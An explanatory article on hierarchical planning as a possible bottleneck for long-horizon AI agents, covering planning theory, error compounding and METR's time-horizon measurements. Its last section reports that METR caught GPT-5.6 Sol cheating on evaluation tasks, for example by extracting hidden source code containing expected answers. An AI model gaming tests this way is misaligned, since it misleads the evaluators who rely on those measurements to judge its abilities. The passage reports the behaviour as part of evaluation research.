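# Hierarchical planning as a bottleneck for AI agents with long-term goals

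## What hierarchical planning is and what it means to call it the bottleneck

Hierarchical planning is a way of reaching a distant goal by planning at two or more levels of detail. An agent picks intermediate results to aim for at the upper levels and works out how to achieve each of them at the lower levels, until it arrives at steps it can take directly. People plan this way constantly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a doctorate, which takes about a trillion actions, including the command to a finger to type a single character of the application letter.

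Some researchers hold that AI systems are bad at planning across levels of abstraction, and that this keeps them from finishing long projects or running part of a business alone. They call hierarchical planning the bottleneck, meaning the part of a system whose improvement would raise overall performance most. The bottleneck could also be another part. An agent with excellent plans may still fail because it makes mistakes in carrying them out, forgets what it did last week, misreads a screen or knows too little about its field.

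### A shop that must end the quarter with more cash

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts. Suppose an agent runs a small online shop that sells mugs. On 1 January, the owner gives it an account with $5,000 and a goal, which is the final state it has to bring about. The goal is to have more money in the account on 31 March than on 1 January. The work falls into three levels.

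| Level | What the agent decides there |
|---|---|
| Top | Stay profitable until the end of the quarter |
| Middle | Restock, set prices, ship parcels, pay bills |
| Bottom | Send this email, place this order, print this label |

A subgoal is an intermediate state or result that the agent aims at because it serves the final goal, such as having two hundred mugs in the storeroom by 1 February. A high-level action, such as "restock the shop", is a step that the agent must break down before it can carry it out. Refinement replaces a high-level action with a sequence of more detailed actions. To restock the shop, the agent might check the stock count, ask two suppliers for quotes, compare them, place an order and note the delivery date. Refinement stops at primitive actions, the smallest steps the agent can take directly. These are clicks and tool calls (requests that a model sends to another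 program, such as a mail client) for a software agent, and motor commands for a robot.

The agent can refine its plan as it goes. Russell points out that people plan the next few minutes in detail and next year only vaguely, and fill in the detail as the date approaches. At any moment, the agent needs only one primitive action ready to execute. On 1 January, the shop agent has to know which email to send next, but it can leave "restock for March" unrefined for weeks.

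An agent's planner chooses subgoals, and its executor carries them out. In many agents one language model does both, while in others a planning model hands each subgoal to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own instructions. The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop in which the model acts and sees the result, and it provides the tools, the memory and any subagents. Two agents built on the same model can therefore plan quite differently, and a failure may be caused by the harness rather than the model.

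Now the supplier writes that the mugs will come three weeks late. The plan was sensible and the executor made no mistake, but the remaining subgoals no longer fit the situation, and revising them is called replanning. The agent might buy a smaller batch elsewhere, or raise the price of the mugs it has left so that they last. An agent that cannot replan keeps paying for advertisements even after it runs out of mugs.

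Hierarchical planning is appealing mostly because it leaves a planner with fewer steps to arrange. If the shop agent makes 100 tool calls a day, an invented but plausible figure, it will make about 9,000 over the quarter. Nobody could list them all in advance, because most depend on what customers and suppliers do in the meantime. Russell argues that with suitable high-level actions, a planner has to arrange only a dozen or so steps, each covering a large piece of the work. He thinks of these actions as a library that a culture builds up and passes on. "Buy a plane ticket" is one such action today, but in 1910 the same result would have taken long and unpredictable research, letters and negotiation with aviation pioneers.

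### The trip from New York to Paris

The other stock example comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) describes a person sitting in an NYU office who wants to be in Paris. At the top level, the objective is to reduce the distance to Paris, which gives the planner the subgoal of reaching an airport. One level down, the objective is to reduce the distance to the airport, which means going down to the street and taking a taxi. The state that the planner predicts at one level becomes the objective for the level below. Many choices stay open along the way, including whether to fly from Newark or Kennedy, which airline to use, whether to take a taxi or a train, and whether to hail the taxi or call one.

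Nobody plans such a trip muscle by muscle. LeCun repeated the point at Davos in January 2026, where, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he distinguished the levels by timescale, from milliseconds for muscle control to far longer for getting to an airport. His explanation relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts what state follows from an action. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why one such model would not be enough. Lower levels predict the near future in detail, and higher levels can predict further ahead because they leave out detail. LeCun added that deciding which level to use for a given problem is "a different story", so his account leaves that part of the method open.

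The lowest-level steps of the trip are muscle movements, while those of the shop are emails and orders, and LeCun treats that difference as important. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the interviewer pressed him on where a language model would start to fail at the Paris problem. He granted that a model trained for it could produce the plan down to the level that words can express, but said it could not get from there to climbing down the stairs or standing up from a chair. He also said that most people use high-level plans they have seen others use, rather than inventing their own, and that a person who had never heard of aeroplanes would probably not work out how to reach Paris either.

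This concession matters for office work because people have described restocking, pricing and paying bills in writing many times, and the shop agent's primitive actions are themselves pieces of text. LeCun's argument about the missing link to the physical level therefore applies fully to a robot that has to pack the mugs, but much less to the agent that orders them. His second complaint does apply to the shop agent. He told Manyika that a pure language model does not search for a course of action that leads to a desired state, so it needs training for the situations it will meet and can fail badly in an unfamiliar one. Unlike a late delivery, a supplier going bankrupt while holding the shop's deposit may be unfamiliar to the agent.

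### The claim and the people who make it

The strong version of the bottleneck claim is that AI systems cannot plan hierarchically and that long projects are impossible without such planning, while the weak version is that hierarchical planning is the largest of several limits. The two versions need very different evidence, but writers on the subject do not keep them separate.

Russell has come closest to the strong form. He wrote in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that meaningful goals in the real world may take billions of motor commands, and that planning on that scale "is impossible" without the ability to conceive of new high-level actions. In *Human Compatible* he says that if people supply the hierarchy, including the ways to refine each high-level action, existing algorithms can build complex plans with it and carry them out. But he thinks we lack a method by which a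 machine could construct the hierarchy itself. He asks whether a robot that knows only that it can send currents to its motors could discover standing up. Rewarding it for raising its head would not count, because the person who sets that reward already knows what standing up is. The robot would have to find out for itself that standing is a useful step in many other plans.

Russell called this capability "the most important step needed to reach human-level AI". He also thought that it could arrive at any moment, perhaps by combining existing ideas. In a November 2019 interview with getAbstract, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he ranked planning over long timescales first among four breakthroughs still to come. The others were real understanding of language, control over the machine's own thinking, and learning that builds on earlier learning.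 He said that the game-playing program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions. By 2022 he was listing "decision-making over long timescales" alongside other areas that needed breakthroughs, without ranking it. Russell mostly makes the weak form of the bottleneck claim, and occasionally the strong form.

If a culture stores its high-level actions in its language, as in Russell's picture of the library, a model trained on most of what people have written may learn many of them without discovering any itself. A shop agent, for example, doesn't need to invent "restock". Russell could hardly have considered this in 2019. Whether the agent can choose well among such actions over three months, and refine them into steps that work, is a separate question from the one he asked.

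LeCun's wording is just as firm. According to the Stellar Moments summary of the Davos talk, he called hierarchical planning a "completely unsolved problem in AI". Yet in the Harvard lecture he listed it as one of several missing pieces, along with world models, common sense, memory and reasoning, and he told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" were needed. In these texts, he never says that planning alone would be enough. He proposes an architecture that learns world models at several levels from video and other sensory data.

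The bluntest recent version is Yarrow Bouchard's essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that thinks, plans and learns as competently as a person. Bouchard names six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The example of hierarchical planning is making a sandwich, which includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat if it doesn't move. Bouchard asserts that language models "have made no progress on any of these problems".

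Readers objected at once. One offered to bet that a video model from 2025 would beat one from 2023. Another pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had reached human-level scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, which looks like at least some progress on generalization and data efficiency. Both replies weaken the sweeping sentence, but neither is about hierarchical planning. Bouchard also gives no measurement of planning that a critic could contest, arguing that for now people should judge progress by reading the research and warning against putting numbers on it too early. It is also hard to use the essay to support calling planning the bottleneck, because an AI system could need all six things without any one of them being the main constraint.

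### Rival explanations

Suppose the mug shop has $900 in its account on 31 March. The planner may have caused this by spending nearly everything on stock in January and leaving nothing for February's bills, but the same balance could have several other causes.

- *Execution errors.* The plan called for 200 mugs and the agent typed 2,000.
- *Memory.* It forgot that it had already ordered, and ordered again.
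- *Perception.* It misread the stock page and kept selling mugs that had run out.
- *Domain judgement.* It did not know that mugs sell before Christmas and sit on the shelf in February, or what price customers would put up with.

Lack of trust is a different kind of constraint, because it can hold an agent back even when the agent does nothing wrong. If the owner insists on approving every payment, the agent cannot run the shop alone, however good its plans are.

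The people who stress planning also supply the best-known arguments for other bottlenecks. In his Harvard slides, LeCun gives a formula for how errors compound. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This argument is about execution, so it would apply even to a model with perfect plans. Bouchard quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was asked to suppose that language models had disappointed economically and explain why. Sutskever chose reliability, because people would still have to check all the answers. Bouchard adds that many jobs require accuracy closer to 99.999% than to 90%.

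### How to test for a bottleneck

When an agent fails at a project, it may have planned badly or carried out the plan badly. Researchers can test which by replacing one part at a time. First, they give the agent a good plan to carry out and measure how much its performance improves. Then they let the agent make its own plan, have a reliable person or system carry it out, and compare the two gains.

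In a toy model, success requires that the agent's plan is good enough, which has probability p, and that it executes a good plan without a fatal mistake, which has probability x. If the two are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p × x. With p = 0.4 and x = 0.8, it succeeds 32% of the time. Supplying a good plan raises that to 80%, while making execution reliable raises it only to 40%, so planning is the bottleneck. Smaller improvements to planning also help more, since raising p by 0.1 adds 8 percentage points and raising x by 0.1 adds 4. If the two values were swapped, execution would be the bottleneck. The bottleneck also changes as systems improve, because fixing the weaker part eventually leaves the other one as the constraint.

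In real agents, the two probabilities are not independent, because a good planner can correct an executor's mistake, for example by noticing the 2,000 mugs and cancelling the order. A careful experimenter therefore also runs a condition with both parts supplied. If the agent still fails there, the cause is probably something outside both, such as memory or perception.

It is harder to decide what counts as supplying a plan. "Order 200 blue mugs from the second supplier at $4 each" includes domain judgement as well as a subgoal. A plan that lists every click leaves the executor no refinement to do and little to get wrong. A plan written on 1 January and never updated doesn't test replanning, which may be most of the work over a quarter. The same problem arises when a human carries out the plan, because an assistant who quietly corrects a foolish instruction is doing some of the planning.

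The strong claim predicts that, in such a test, agents with better execution, memory and perception will still fail at long projects as often as before. A single system that finished such projects without planning hierarchically would refute it. The weak claim predicts only that a better plan will bring the largest gain, which could be true of a household robot but false of the shop.

Other evidence bears on the claim less directly. Theory can show when subgoals make a problem easier, but not whether a particular AI system is unable to find them. Measurements of how success falls with task length (the number of dependent steps a task needs) show that long tasks are hard, which nearly every explanation of why agents fail predicts. If an agent does better with a separate planning level, that is stronger evidence, provided the added level didn't also bring more computing time or information.

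In a simulated business, researchers can run the same quarter many times and read every message the agent wrote, so they can often tell whether a bad plan or a forgotten order came first. However, the simulated customers are only as difficult as the programmers made them. Trials in real businesses involve real customers, but each is usually run only once, and people step in when things go wrong. Usage records and surveys cover far more cases and measure how much people still supervise agents, which can have several causes. An owner might approve every payment because they doubt the agent's plans or its arithmetic, or because their accountant requires a signature.

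## Theory: when splitting a goal into subgoals makes it easier and when it fails

Subgoals help because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Suppose an agent has b choices at every step and its goal is d steps away. If it can't tell which choices are promising, it may have to try about b^d sequences of actions. If it has k evenly spaced subgoals, the last of which is the goal itself, it can search for a path to each one in turn. Each search covers d/k steps, so the total falls to about k × b^(d/k) sequences. Planning researchers associate this calculation with the computer scientist Richard Korf.

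With three choices at each of twenty steps, a blind search has 3^20 possible sequences to try, or about 3.5 billion. Four subgoals spaced five steps apart cut this to 4 × 3^5 = 972. Uneven spacing reduces the saving. If the first subgoal is 17 steps away and the other three follow one step apart, the agent still has about 129 million sequences to try, nearly all of them before the first subgoal.

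A long project needs more than one layer of subgoals. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, analyse a planner that first solves a simplified version of the problem and then fills the gaps between the steps of that solution, level by level. Suppose a plan has 10,000 steps, slightly more than the mug shop's quarter, and each step at one level expands into ten at the next. The planner makes one search at the top level, then 10, 100 and 1,000 at the levels below. Each of these 1,111 searches covers 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, for a total of about 66 million, including the work of finding the subgoals. Blind search would face 3^10,000 sequences, a number with 4,772 digits.

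These savings depend on two assumptions. The agent must have the right subgoals, and reaching one of them must not undo another.

The first assumption is easy to underrate. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) pointed out that a puzzle always has a perfect series of subgoals, each one move closer to the solution. An agent that could recognise those states would hardly need to search, but for a hard puzzle, nobody can recognise them without searching through the possibilities or storing them all in a table. A subgoal is therefore useful only if the agent can recognise it before solving the rest of the problem. For example, an agent can tell when there are two hundred mugs in the storeroom, but not when it has reached "a position from which the quarter will end well".

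### Three blocks and two subgoals

The best-known example of subgoals that undo one another uses three toy blocks. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C sits on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C".

Suppose the agent begins with "A on B". C is in the way, so it moves C to the table and then puts A on B. To reach the other subgoal, it has to pick up B, but A is now on top of B. Taking A off undoes the first subgoal, so after putting B on C, the agent has to put A on B again, for a total of five moves.

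Starting with "B on C" is no better. Both blocks are clear, so the agent puts B on C in one move. But C is still on A, so A is now under two blocks. To free A, the agent has to take B off again and move C to the table. Even if it then puts B back on C before moving A, it needs five moves in all.

The best plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve the subgoal "A on B", and the second serves "B on C". An agent that finishes one subgoal before considering the other will find this plan only by luck, because it would have to move C to the table before putting B on C, which the subgoal "B on C" doesn't require.

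Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER built stacks of blocks in the early 1970s. HACKER at first treated its subgoals as independent, and ran debugging routines when they were not. Another repair is goal regression, which Earl Sacerdoti describes in his survey of planning research (Sacerdoti, in *Automatic Problem Solving*).

The planner keeps its plan for the first subgoal, which moves C to the table and then A onto B. It works out that for the second subgoal to hold after the last move, B must already be on C before it. So it inserts the move of B onto C between the two existing moves, which gives the three-move plan.

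Korf attributes the difficulty to the choice of subgoals rather than to the blocks themselves. If the agent also has the subgoal of putting the tower's bottom block on the table, it can build from the bottom up without undoing anything. He calls a set of subgoals serializable if the agent can achieve them in some order without having to undo any it has already achieved.

Rubik's Cube is much harder to repair in this way. The natural subgoals are to get each small piece into its place, but every published solution Korf knew of disturbs pieces that are already in place, at least temporarily. Counting correct pieces doesn't measure progress either. Korf searched all 3,674,160 states of the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and compared four such measures with the true distance to the solution. None correlated positively with that distance, and the states that scored closest to a solved cube were farther from the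 solution than the average state.

His remedy was the macro-operator, a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb pieces already in place but restores them by the end and adds one more. His program found its own macros in about the time it would have needed to solve a single scrambled cube without them. This is an early example of a machine building its own high-level actions, which researchers later also tried to achieve with options and other learned hierarchies.

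In a business, subgoals often clash over money. Suppose the mug shop has $500 in its account, needs $400 for new stock and has $200 in rent coming due. It can afford either one, but together they cost $600. Changing the order, which helped with the blocks, doesn't help here, because restocking first leaves $100 for rent and paying the rent first leaves $300 for stock. The agent has to change a subgoal, perhaps by ordering only $300 worth of mugs, or add one, such as making $100 in sales before the rent is due.

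Interactions like this quickly reduce the savings. Bacchus and Yang note that when several stretches of a plan interact, the planner has to search for them together as one longer stretch. In the twenty-step example, an interaction between two of the four stretches means searching 3^10 sequences for that pair, which raises the total from 972 to 59,535. If all four interact, the planner again has to search 3.5 billion sequences.

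### Abstract plans that the planner cannot fill in

A planner that finds its own subgoals has a further problem, because it chooses them while ignoring details that may matter. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes the classic example, ABSTRIPS, which was built on an earlier planner called STRIPS. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. ABSTRIPS ranks the preconditions by importance. At the top level it plans as if only the most important ones existed, and at each lower level it brings in the next group and adds steps to satisfy them.

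Ordering mugs, for instance, requires a supplier who sells them, enough cash, and a working login for the supplier's website. The agent can reset a password in a few steps, so it can safely leave the login out of its first draft. If it also leaves out the cash, the plan "restock, then pay the rent" looks sound, and the agent discovers it is $100 short only when it fills in the amounts.

Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, named the condition that rules this out. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract plan that is sound at its own level, so it never has to go back and pick a different one. The shop's hierarchy lacks the property if its top level ignores cash. "Sell some mugs, restock, pay the rent" and "restock, pay the rent" look equally good at that level, but the agent can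 carry out only the first.

Early theory mostly relied on assumptions that ruled out such problems. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Craig Knoblock showed that, under a set of assumptions, a hierarchy can reduce search from exponential to linear in solution length. He acknowledged in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* that these assumptions "would be difficult to guarantee in general".

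Bacchus and Yang worked out what happens without the downward refinement property. In their model, each abstract plan has B possible refinements at the next level down, and the planner can refine any given plan further with probability p. If p = 1, the property holds. If p is lower, the planner may descend several levels, reach a dead end and have to backtrack.

The planner's work depends on the product pB, the average number of a plan's refinements that the planner can refine further. When pB is below one, a plan that can't succeed usually runs out of refinements quickly, so the planner rejects many plans but wastes little time on each. When pB is above one and p is still below one, an abstract plan that can't succeed can have more and more promising refinements at each level, and the planner has to try them all before it gives up on the plan. The work then grows by a factor on the order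 of (pB)^(n − 1), where n is the number of levels. With ten refinements per plan, a 50% chance of refining each one and four levels, the factor is 5^3 = 125.

Adding levels can therefore increase the planner's work, even though it saves a lot in the ideal case. The work is greatest at intermediate values of p and falls again as p approaches one, because the planner then rarely picks an abstract plan it can't refine. Bacchus and Yang found that hierarchies with a low p usually fall in the intermediate range, since most abstract plans have many possible refinements and p is seldom as low as 1/B. Their experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, AbTweak, agreed with the model. Abstraction saved effort only when the planner could refine most of its abstract plans, and sometimes it made the planner less efficient.

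They also showed that a hierarchy usually does better if refinement is more likely to succeed at lower levels. Failures then tend to happen early, before the planner has put much work into a plan. For example, the shop agent would check whether it can afford the stock before comparing suppliers.

### Recipes for breaking down tasks

ABSTRIPS forms its high-level plans by leaving conditions out. Most practical planning systems between the late 1970s and the early 1990s instead used hand-written recipes for breaking each task into smaller ones, an approach called hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. It had little theory behind it until *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defined it formally and analysed how hard it is.

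A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on their order and on what must be true before or after each task. For example, a trip from Washington to Las Vegas could consist of going there, getting rich, seeing a show and going home, and the traveller may insist on getting rich before the show. A method is a recipe for refining a task, such as going from one city to another by renting a car and driving it. The planner uses methods to replace tasks until only primitive actions remain, then looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

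The recipes restrict which plans the planner can produce, often deliberately. If an agent without a driving licence has the goal of being in New York, an ordinary planner might include learning to drive in the plan. A recipe can prevent this by allowing travel by car only for agents who already have a licence. Recipes can also describe tasks that a final state cannot. A round trip to New York ends where it began, so a planner given only the final state as its goal would return an empty plan.

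This extra expressive power makes planning harder. Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every problem whether a plan exists. A program that works through the possible refinements will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

Their proof uses formal grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only letters are left. Methods replace tasks in the same way until only primitive actions are left, so a planning problem can imitate a grammar. Erol and colleagues built a problem that imitates two grammars at once, where each letter from the first must be followed by the same letter from the second. A plan exists only if both grammars can produce the same word, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can decide this for every pair of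 grammars of this type.

The result is surprising at first because the world in such a problem has only finitely many states. An agent that only has to reach a certain state never needs to visit any state twice, so the planner can limit the length of the plans it checks, which leaves a finite number of them. A task network can require the agent to return to the same state repeatedly, which removes that limit.

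The proof depends on tasks that can contain further copies of themselves and on the agent interleaving the steps of different tasks. Removing either condition makes the problem decidable, though not necessarily easy.

| Restriction on the task networks | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Tasks break down only into tasks of a lower level, never into themselves | Decidable |
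| All tasks follow a fixed sequence, with no interleaving | Decidable, in at most doubly exponential time |
| At most one task still needs refining, with a fixed place among the others | Decidable, but may need exponential memory |
| Only primitive actions, so that the planner just schedules them | NP-complete: checking a schedule is quick, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one |

Manufacturing often meets the second condition, because factories make components and then assemble them into a product. Giving the planner more freedom can also help. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that the problem becomes decidable if the planner may add tasks that no recipe calls for.

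The mug shop has both troublesome features. "Run the shop" naturally breaks down into running the shop today and then running it from tomorrow, and the agent interleaves these steps with keeping the books. However, the quarter ends on 31 March and the agent can make only a limited number of tool calls a day. The number of possible plans is therefore finite, so undecidability is not an obstacle, but there are still so many plans that searching them is difficult.

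### Proving that an abstract plan works

The shop's abstract plan failed because the description of "restock" included the mugs but not the cash. Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe developed a way to describe high-level actions that avoids such gaps. Russell explains it in *Life*, the slides of a 2013 conference talk. They describe an action by its reachable set, which is every state the agent could reach through its choice of refinement. They call this "angelic" because the agent itself makes the choices the plan leaves open, and will make them in its own favour.

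Suppose the shop has $500 and can buy either 100 mugs for $220 or 200 mugs for $400. The reachable set of "restock" then contains two states: 100 new mugs with $280 left, and 200 new mugs with $100 left. The agent can pay the $200 rent from the first state but not from the second, so the plan "restock, then pay the rent" has one possible outcome, with 100 new mugs, the rent paid and $80 in the account. If the goal is to pay the rent and have at least 100 new mugs, the agent can tell that the plan works before it writes any emails. If the goal requires 200 new mugs, it can discard the plan without refining it.

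Exact reachable sets are often too complicated to write down, so the researchers use two approximations. The upper set includes every state the action can reach and possibly some it cannot, while the lower set includes only states it certainly can reach. A plan works if its lower set contains a goal state and fails if its upper set contains none. The planner has to refine only the plans that meet neither condition.

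Russell illustrates this with a gripper that moves blocks around a small warehouse. The lower description of moving the gripper to a square guarantees its arrival only when the square is free and the whole top row is clear, although the gripper may still be able to get there in other cases. In one test with a 90-step solution, neither a flat planner nor a hierarchical planner without these descriptions finished within 10,000 seconds.

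Russell calls the downward refinement property the "Holy Grail" of HTN planning, and reports a theorem that it always holds if the descriptions of the high-level actions are true. Writing true descriptions is then the hard part. For the warehouse, a programmer can derive them from the rules of the simulation. For "restock", the descriptions would have to cover prices, stock levels and delivery times at every supplier. The supplier also decides whether the mugs arrive on time, so the agent cannot treat a punctual delivery as a state it can choose. In 2013, Russell listed uncertainty, hidden information and simultaneous actions among the things the method still had to handle.

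### From worst cases to working agents

The figure of 3.5 billion sequences applies to an agent with no information about which actions are promising. A language model's training data usually includes descriptions of similar tasks, and the model rarely treats all its options as equally promising. If this information narrows three choices per step to an average of 1.2, a twenty-step search covers only about 38 sequences, far fewer than the 972 that blind search needs even with subgoals. Good guesses can therefore replace a hierarchy for short tasks, but not for arbitrarily long ones, because over 10,000 steps the number of sequences for the same agent would have 792 digits.

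An agent can also avoid the search by taking a reasonable next step, seeing what happens and choosing again. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern how hard it is to work out a plan in advance. But an agent that doesn't plan ahead makes commitments that turn out to be mistakes, and its errors build up. Russell's view that planning over billions of motor commands is impossible without high-level actions fits the arithmetic well, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that every long project requires that kind of planning.

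Undecidability is even weaker evidence for the strong form of the bottleneck claim. It applies to any procedure, including one that a human manager follows, yet people still run shops. It is also a worst-case result, meaning that no method can handle every problem of a certain type, and the hard ones may never come up in retail. It therefore cannot explain why an AI agent would fail at a task that people manage.

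The theory is useful for predicting where a planner will go wrong. An agent that plans restocking and rent separately will eventually commit the same money to both, even if it carries out each step perfectly. If it has $500 and needs $600 to cover both, for example, researchers can check its records to see whether it compared those amounts before placing the restocking order.

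## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent with a perfect plan can still fail to carry it out, because small chances of error at each step add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks.

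The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. But a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test that scores single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to stall while the length of the tasks models can finish is still growing exponentially.

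Running the mug shop for a quarter takes about 9,000 tool calls. To have an even chance of finishing without an error, the agent would have to average no more than one error in about 13,000 calls, and for an 80% chance, one in about 40,000. Few human shopkeepers are that accurate, but their shops survive because most mistakes are harmless or someone notices them in time.

### What checking does

Suppose the agent checks each step, catches 90% of errors, and can retry a step once after catching an error. A step now succeeds if it goes right the first time (0.99), or if it goes wrong, the agent catches the error and the retry works (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99). These probabilities add up to 0.99891, so the agent completes a 300-step task 72% of the time instead of 5%.

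Nearly all the remaining failures come from errors that the check missed. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate only from 72% to 74%, while a check that caught every error would raise it to 97% with a single retry. A check that caught half the errors would lower it to 22%.

The calculation also assumes that the retry is independent of the first attempt. If the agent misread the supplier's price list the first time, it may well misread it again. If only half of the retries succeed, the 72% chance of success falls to 19%. Good checks can still help an agent complete long tasks, and in one experiment language models completed a puzzle of more than a million steps.

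LeCun's formula for compounding errors is the same model with tokens as the steps. It assumes that one wrong token puts the right answer permanently out of reach. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a project. Under the formula, it needs an error rate below about seven in a million for an even chance of success. But agents can fix some errors. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and correct the line.

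Sinha and colleagues adopt LeCun's assumptions only to illustrate the arithmetic, and note that real models may correct their mistakes. They also found that accuracy per step can fall during a task, partly because models that have seen their own errors make more of them. The formula leaves out both effects, so it can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Finding out how quickly success declines requires measurements on real tasks.

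### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, not by the number of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time.

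The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set they took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results that the group keeps up to date, explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead.
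2. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the points where the curve crosses those two levels.

The curve can be written as P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports that METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would give GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

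A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, based on how long they take a person. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, partly because they take fewer actions. Two tasks with the same human time may also need very different numbers of steps.

METR requires the parts of a long task to be connected. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers their earlier attempts. The measure is relevant to planning because the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

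### From thirty seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. The later figures in this table come from reports by the technology site The Decoder and the journalist Hamza Faisal.

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
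| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to more than 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

GPT-5 has two values because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected the measurements. The exact values therefore depend on the edition, but the overall rise is far larger than these changes.

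The rise also seems to have sped up. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information of a 3.6-month doubling time.

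The largest values are the least certain. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but the best models now solve some of the hardest ones in the set. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so a single success or failure could noticeably move the top of the curve. In May, when METR added Mythos Preview, it marked values above 16 hours as unreliable.

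METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate for this model depends so heavily on how METR treats such runs that METR doesn't regard any figure in the range as reliable.

The November update added much longer tasks, which should improve measurement at the top of the scale. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates.

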